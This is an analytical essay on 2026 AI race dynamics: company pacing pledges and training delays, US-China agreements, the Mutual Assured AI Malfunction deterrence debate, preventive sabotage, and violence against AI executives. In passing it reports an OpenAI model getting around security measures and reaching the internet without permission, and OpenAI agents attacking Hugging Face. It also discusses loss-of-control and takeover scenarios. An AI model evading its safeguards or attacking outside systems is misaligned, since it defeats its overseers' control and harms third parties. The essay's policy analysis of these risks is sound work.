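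On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

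Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

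Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Altman also pledged that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, which was the year's clearest case of one company following another. Admitting evaluators doesn't slow any company down, but it makes a later promise to slow down easier to check. The companies have made few such promises so far.

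Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison between the evaluators Anthropic invites in and the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't. An invited evaluator can report a broken promise, but Anthropic decides what happens next.

### OpenAI's pauses and the September agreements

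OpenAI went further than Anthropic that month, but not in response to Amodei. It delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz. On 28 September it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

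OpenAI acted alone in both cases, and no law or agreement required it to. Halting the release hurt OpenAI only briefly, since it had GPT-6.2 Astra on the market by 17 November, seven weeks later. Its rivals didn't visibly wait, and Anthropic and Google both released new models that same month. They may have slowed their training privately, but the releases are what one would expect if rivals saw OpenAI's trouble as an opportunity.

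The two agreements governments arranged that month had more participants but required less of them. Axios reported that on 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called it an AI dialogue. The two sides planned another exchange by November. Neither side promised to limit anything, but being able to ask about an accident could keep one side from mistaking it for an attack.

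Four days later Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Nearly every American competitor signed, probably because the accord required so little of them.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment.

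The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects, after already moving dozens. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, given how close his American rivals are. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, the delay uses up nearly half of that lead, compared with a quarter or less of a lead of six to twelve months over China. The delay doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells, so the company loses no current revenue. How much the delay hurts Anthropic will depend on whether rivals use the time to overtake it.

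Anthropic also began a trial rule that requires it to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on more capable ones. The wait adds at most 16% to the time needed to build a generation that would otherwise take 90 days, and at most 47% to one that would take 30. The true slowdown would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. Amodei suggested that a law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. That could nearly double the time for a 90-day generation.

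Anthropic can end all of these measures at any time. Amodei wrote that the company would stop building AI if it came to believe that it couldn't do so safely, but Anthropic would make that judgment itself. In February, the company had dropped an earlier promise to pause, partly because of competition.

Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay later the same day, proposing shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. In Lotz's account, they echoed Amodei's concerns but didn't offer a matching delay. OpenAI had already delayed training in September, so it could fairly say it had gone first, but neither company slowed down because the other had.

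### What critics say about motives

Some critics think Amodei wants to slow down his competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, says Anthropic's lobbyists want the new rules to cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The most advanced models use about a hundred times as many. Sacks argues that the lower threshold would cover start-ups that adapt free models and can't afford to comply, according to *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews that shares his suspicion.

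If Sacks is right about the threshold, this is a good argument against that part of the law. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic would delay its own model, and the proposed rules would also let regulators block Anthropic's training runs. A simple test would be whether Anthropic would accept a threshold high enough to cover only itself and its closest rivals.

The argument from timing is weaker, because critics can find a selfish motive whether a company is pulling ahead or falling behind. In September Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, which would give it a reason to keep everyone where they were. In December OhmyNews noted that Google was catching up, and saw this as a reason for Anthropic to call for a slowdown. What a company gives up is better evidence of its sincerity than its position in the race. Karpf observed that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's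 share sale, and OhmyNews noted that the company released a new Claude model after the September essay.

Other critics want more restraint. In September, Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) criticized executives for not slowing down voluntarily, a complaint that Anthropic's later delay partly addresses. Common Dreams reports that safety experts think the November plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

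Congress may matter more next year. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats take control of both houses in January. A law could bind every American company at once, which none of the voluntary steps in 2026 did. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has opposed Amodei on China and open models all year, was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

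### What would count as reciprocity

A rival reciprocates when it responds to the leader's restraint by giving up something it would otherwise have done, in a way the leader can check. By that standard, the only example from 2026 is the commitment on evaluators, which was a commitment to openness rather than to a slower pace.

Anthropic's delay gave its rivals little reason to follow. It plans to start training in January whatever they do, so a rival that waits gives up a six-week gain and gets nothing in return. Anthropic could give them a stronger reason by offering to wait another six weeks if OpenAI and Google also hold back their next large training runs, and saying it will start at once if either doesn't. The companies might need the government's permission first, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

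Verifying a slowdown would also require knowing what each company had planned. Training runs often start late because chips or buildings aren't ready, and a company could present an ordinary delay as a voluntary one. Evaluators inside each company could record the planned dates in advance, then check that the chips set aside for a postponed run weren't being used to train something else.

If Chinese AI progress slowed, it would be hard to tell whether China had chosen to slow down or couldn't go faster. If Chinese companies were still using every available chip for training, they would merely have lost a leader to follow. Better evidence of a choice would be companies moving chips from training to safety work, or the government capping the size of training runs and letting foreign inspectors count the chips. Weaker evidence could come sooner if either government used the new incident channel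 to report an accident the other didn't already know about, since it would be giving up some secrecy to make its rival safer.

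## Would sabotage or attack make anyone safer?

A state that doesn't expect its rival to slow down voluntarily could launch a preventive attack, using sabotage or force to stop the rival from gaining a capability it doesn't yet have. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if every major power threatened to do this, none would try to dominate the others with AI. Critics of the paper think such threats would fail or start a war.

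### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If one state tries to reach superintelligence well before anyone else and loses control of the system, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, it could dominate its rivals, who may fear that just as much. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rivals to disable the project whichever outcome they fear. A state that foresees this has little reason to begin, since it would be paying for a project that others won't let it finish.

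They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading powers, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. Building a very large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. States could start with espionage, then move to secret sabotage and then to open cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

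They prefer this to a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the same dangerous capabilities that would trigger the pause, and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. They also reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which they think China would try to disrupt.

The standoff would take work to maintain. Each side has to know what the other won't tolerate and how it would respond, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. Governments should put large data centres far from cities and allow enough inspection for rivals to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. They also have to keep large stocks of AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, who may not be deterred by threats.

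One condition of MAIM is that neither side fortifies its data centres. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, because a country that could block a counterattack might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay vulnerable for a similar reason. They see MAIM as a temporary arrangement that would give states time and a motive to develop better ways of checking on each other.

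### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and find that AI lacks most of them or may lack them. These are five of the seven:

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| **A clear line** | Launching a missile crosses it | Progress comes in many small steps |
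| **Warning** | The other side can see a launch | Developers may hide or disperse their work |
| **A known attacker** | The victim knows who fired | AI could imitate another country's hackers |
| **Forces that survive an attack** | Each side could still hit back | Nobody knows |
| **A response that works** | Almost certain to do terrible damage | The victim may rebuild or move its project |

Mazarr's more basic objection, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that the Cold War never became open war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to do so.

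In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, accept that the two doctrines work differently. They say that MAIM relies on prevention, so it doesn't need retaliation or a known attacker. Sabotage stops a project even if the victim never learns who did it.

This is a good answer to two of the objections in the table, but it means that much more depends on whether the sabotage works. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a criticism from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. It may therefore decide to continue the project and risk sabotage.

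Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100, the project costs 10, and sabotage succeeds with probability s (these numbers are invented). The project is worth starting if 100(1 − s) is greater than 10, so the threat of sabotage deters the state only if s is above 90%. If rivals also threaten a penalty worth 50 after successful sabotage, such as cutting off trade, the threshold falls to 60%. When sabotage is less likely to succeed, rivals have to threaten larger penalties, which brings the policy closer to a threat of general conflict.

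Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of research, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking anyone. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would at least know how determined it was.

### Knowing when a rival has gone too far

A country that threatens a rival also has to specify what the rival must not do. Wildeford and Delaney ask where China would draw the line if the United States approached superintelligence gradually, because each step might seem too small to justify a war.

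Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at AI research that runs without human involvement, the full form of recursive self-improvement. They say most forecasts allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think an unclear line can deter. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack must be to bring a nuclear response, but nobody has yet taken down its power grid.

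The comparison with attacks on power grids makes MAIM look better than it is. A state can easily stay away from an unclear line around such attacks because it doesn't need to damage power grids at all. AI companies use their models for research every day and give them a little more of the work each month, so they can't stay far from MAIM's proposed line without giving up something they value highly.

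Rivals would also have trouble seeing how close a company was to superintelligence. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data when it estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's work, but a foreign intelligence agency would have to make a similar judgement from stolen documents and intercepted messages. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the deterrence proposal assumes. Hendrycks is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers.

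Even a fairly good agency would raise false alarms. Suppose two governments each have a 5% chance per month of wrongly concluding that the other has crossed the line, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one makes this mistake within two years is about 91%. Mazarr and his colleagues at RAND fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with near-paranoia.

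Concealment would make the errors worse. Wildeford and Delaney think that developers might spread their work over many sites or move it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI is hard to hide because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that give off a lot of heat. This reply is strong as long as it remains true. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, identifies a similar assumption behind his proposal to enforce a ban with airstrikes. The proposal works only if outsiders can detect some stage of progress at which intervening would prevent superintelligence.

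Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility and panic are problems with any race to superintelligence, and that inspections and agreed warnings would reduce them. They may be right, but states could adopt those measures without threatening each other. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would accept inspectors unless they feared sabotage, while their critics expect that fear to make governments hide what they are doing.

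### The risk of war

A government might also decide that carrying out its threat was too dangerous. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

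Secret sabotage has its own dangers. Rendall and colleagues describe how a state might not know that a rival has compromised its systems, and so might enter a confrontation believing it is stronger than it is.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also concluded that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. MAIM mainly addresses the danger of a trailing state attacking the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the leader is more likely to attack, and its aim would resemble that of a pivotal act.

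The newsletter Import AI concluded from the research that AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for anyone who briefs governments, because a leader who understands the technology may be more willing to attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar pattern in exercises about how the American government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

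Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep watching the other, stay competitive, and disperse and harden its infrastructure against attack. Frelinger and Mueller also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026).

This directly contradicts MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues regard fortified data centres as provocative. Which side is right depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects thousands of small advances that reach some fields years before others, so no country faces a single moment of defeat. In that case, protecting data centres makes an attack pointless and does little harm. If AI could instead leap ahead within months, a rival might see new defences as preparation for such a leap.

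### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the danger of preventive attack is a reason for America not to race. They say the case for racing must assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that states know this and care above all about their own survival.

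If both are true, a rival watching an American project near completion expects to lose its nuclear deterrent and, with it, its independence. That gives it a strong reason to attack while it still can, and it might hope to keep the fighting limited.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race to superintelligence without provoking a rival to attack. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. The United States might hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project that needs so much electricity, equipment and staff. Or the rival might think it could win the race itself, which would mean that the two were too close for either to spend time on safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem. It would stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the research, but that would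 give them more reason to attack.

The same assumptions imply that loss of control is more likely. Rivals could match or interrupt slow progress, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability, and control is hardest to keep during such a jump. Even if the winner kept control of a superintelligence that could defeat any army, the people running it could also use it to seize power at home, so a race meant to protect democracy might lead to its loss in the winning country.

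In one example, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. They see a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back, which they consider just as bad. Racing therefore looks safer. But if racing might also provoke a ruinous war, it becomes the worse choice once the chance of war is above about 11%, because the chance of avoiding both war and loss of control is then less than 80% (0.9 × 0.89 ≈ 0.80).

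The argument works well against anyone who thinks that superintelligence will disarm America's enemies and that those enemies will do nothing to stop it. It is weaker against someone who wants a lead as insurance, in case China is indifferent now but starts racing later. It also doesn't show that an attack is likely, because a rival might fear American retaliation more than American superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the chance of war is some evidence for this.

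### What happened after Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and Iraq never rebuilt the reactor.

Defenders of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor argue that it kept Saddam Hussein from having a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics answer that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that Iraq would have had to make it in front of international inspectors and French technicians. After the raid, Saddam began a much larger secret programme based on enriching uranium. Foreign governments learned its full extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors dismantled it.

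The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi side, concluded that the raid pushed Iraq into a determined weapons programme that it had not had before, but also forced it to use a slower and more difficult method. The dispute can't be fully resolved, because nobody knows what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. But the raid didn't end his ambitions, and the programme that followed was harder to detect.

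An attack on an AI project could backfire in the same way. Suppose a rival is 24 months from its goal and an attack halts its work for 6 months. If the rival then works 1.5 times as fast, it needs 6 + 24/1.5 = 22 months, so it finishes two months earlier than it would have without the attack. If it was only 12 months from its goal, it needs 6 + 12/1.5 = 14 months, so the attack delays it by two months. An earlier attack gives the rival more time to make up the loss, but waiting risks attacking after the system already exists.

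AI would probably be harder to stop than Iraq's Osirak reactor. Osirak was a single site, while a large AI developer can use many data centres and keep copies of its models elsewhere. Iraq also couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964 but decided not to, even though China was far weaker then than it is today.

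Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to America's "ongoing" efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian enrichment equipment. These cases show that sabotage is possible, but attackers had to target the programme repeatedly, and Iran had no nuclear weapons. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. It was already in conflict with the United States, so the bombing is weak evidence of whether a state would start a war over AI.

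### Violence by individuals

Private individuals have also attacked or threatened people connected with AI. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. Nobody was hurt, according to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

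Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that, according to officials, the man charged was carrying a document that threatened AI executives and discussed AI's supposed danger to humanity and "our impending extinction". He allegedly wrote that he had to "lead by example" because he was asking others to kill.

The man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. His lawyer said his client had publicly supported peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, and blamed a mental health crisis rather than any wish to do harm, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing.

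If the officials' account is accurate, the document is good evidence that fear of extinction was one of his motives. It isn't evidence that any writer or organisation persuaded him to use violence. FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* noted at the time that nobody knew what had led him from online discussion to an attack.

Groups that warn about AI condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, said the suspect had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the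 rhetoric and tactics".

An attack four days earlier seems to have had a different cause. Someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a new data centre. The shooter left a note opposing data centres. Residents had objected to the project over pollution and its use of water and power. Nobody had been arrested by late October, so there is no basis for connecting the shooting with fears of superintelligence.

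Threats have also become more common. Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed and that he needed to warn someone. He left without violence and was not arrested (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*).

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reviewed the record last October in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026). According to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), the review found that opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism, but found no coordinated campaign and no link between the two April attackers. Neither attack killed anyone, and most opposition to AI remains peaceful.

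There is no sign that this violence made AI safer. OpenAI kept releasing more powerful models, and when it paused some of its work later in the year, it cited its own security failures. Violence by individuals also can't work as deterrence. A government that threatens sabotage can promise to hold back if its rival complies, but a lone attacker can't make that promise for other attackers. Because anyone can act alone, the unilateralist's curse also applies to a vast number of possible actors rather than a handful of states.

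### Telling deterrence from provocation

Successful deterrence is hard to detect, because a deterred rival looks the same as one that never intended to race. Failure would be easier to recognise. If a government responded to a threat by moving its AI work underground, scattering it or classifying it, the threat would have made the project harder to monitor. If the government instead opened its largest data centres to inspectors and kept people in charge of AI research, the threat might have contributed, particularly if officials cited it as the reason in their private records.

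Governments could test, without threatening anyone, whether outsiders can tell when a developer's internal systems reach a certain degree of automation. A developer could agree to let outside analysts estimate the date without its help, while evaluators inside the company recorded the true date. If the analysts were usually wrong by more than the few months in which sabotage could still make a difference, a threat tied to that degree of automation would be useless or dangerous.

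Role-playing exercises could separate the effect of threats from that of inspections. Organisers could randomly assign some teams to a world where rivals inspect each other and threaten sabotage, and others to one with the same inspections but a mutual promise not to attack. More hidden projects in the first group would support Mazarr, while more broken promises in the second would support Hendrycks and his colleagues. Players don't risk their lives or their countries, so the results would be only suggestive. Researchers could also compare past nuclear programmes that states attacked with similar ones they left alone. Those decisions had real stakes, but attackers choose the programmes they fear most, and those might have grown faster anyway.
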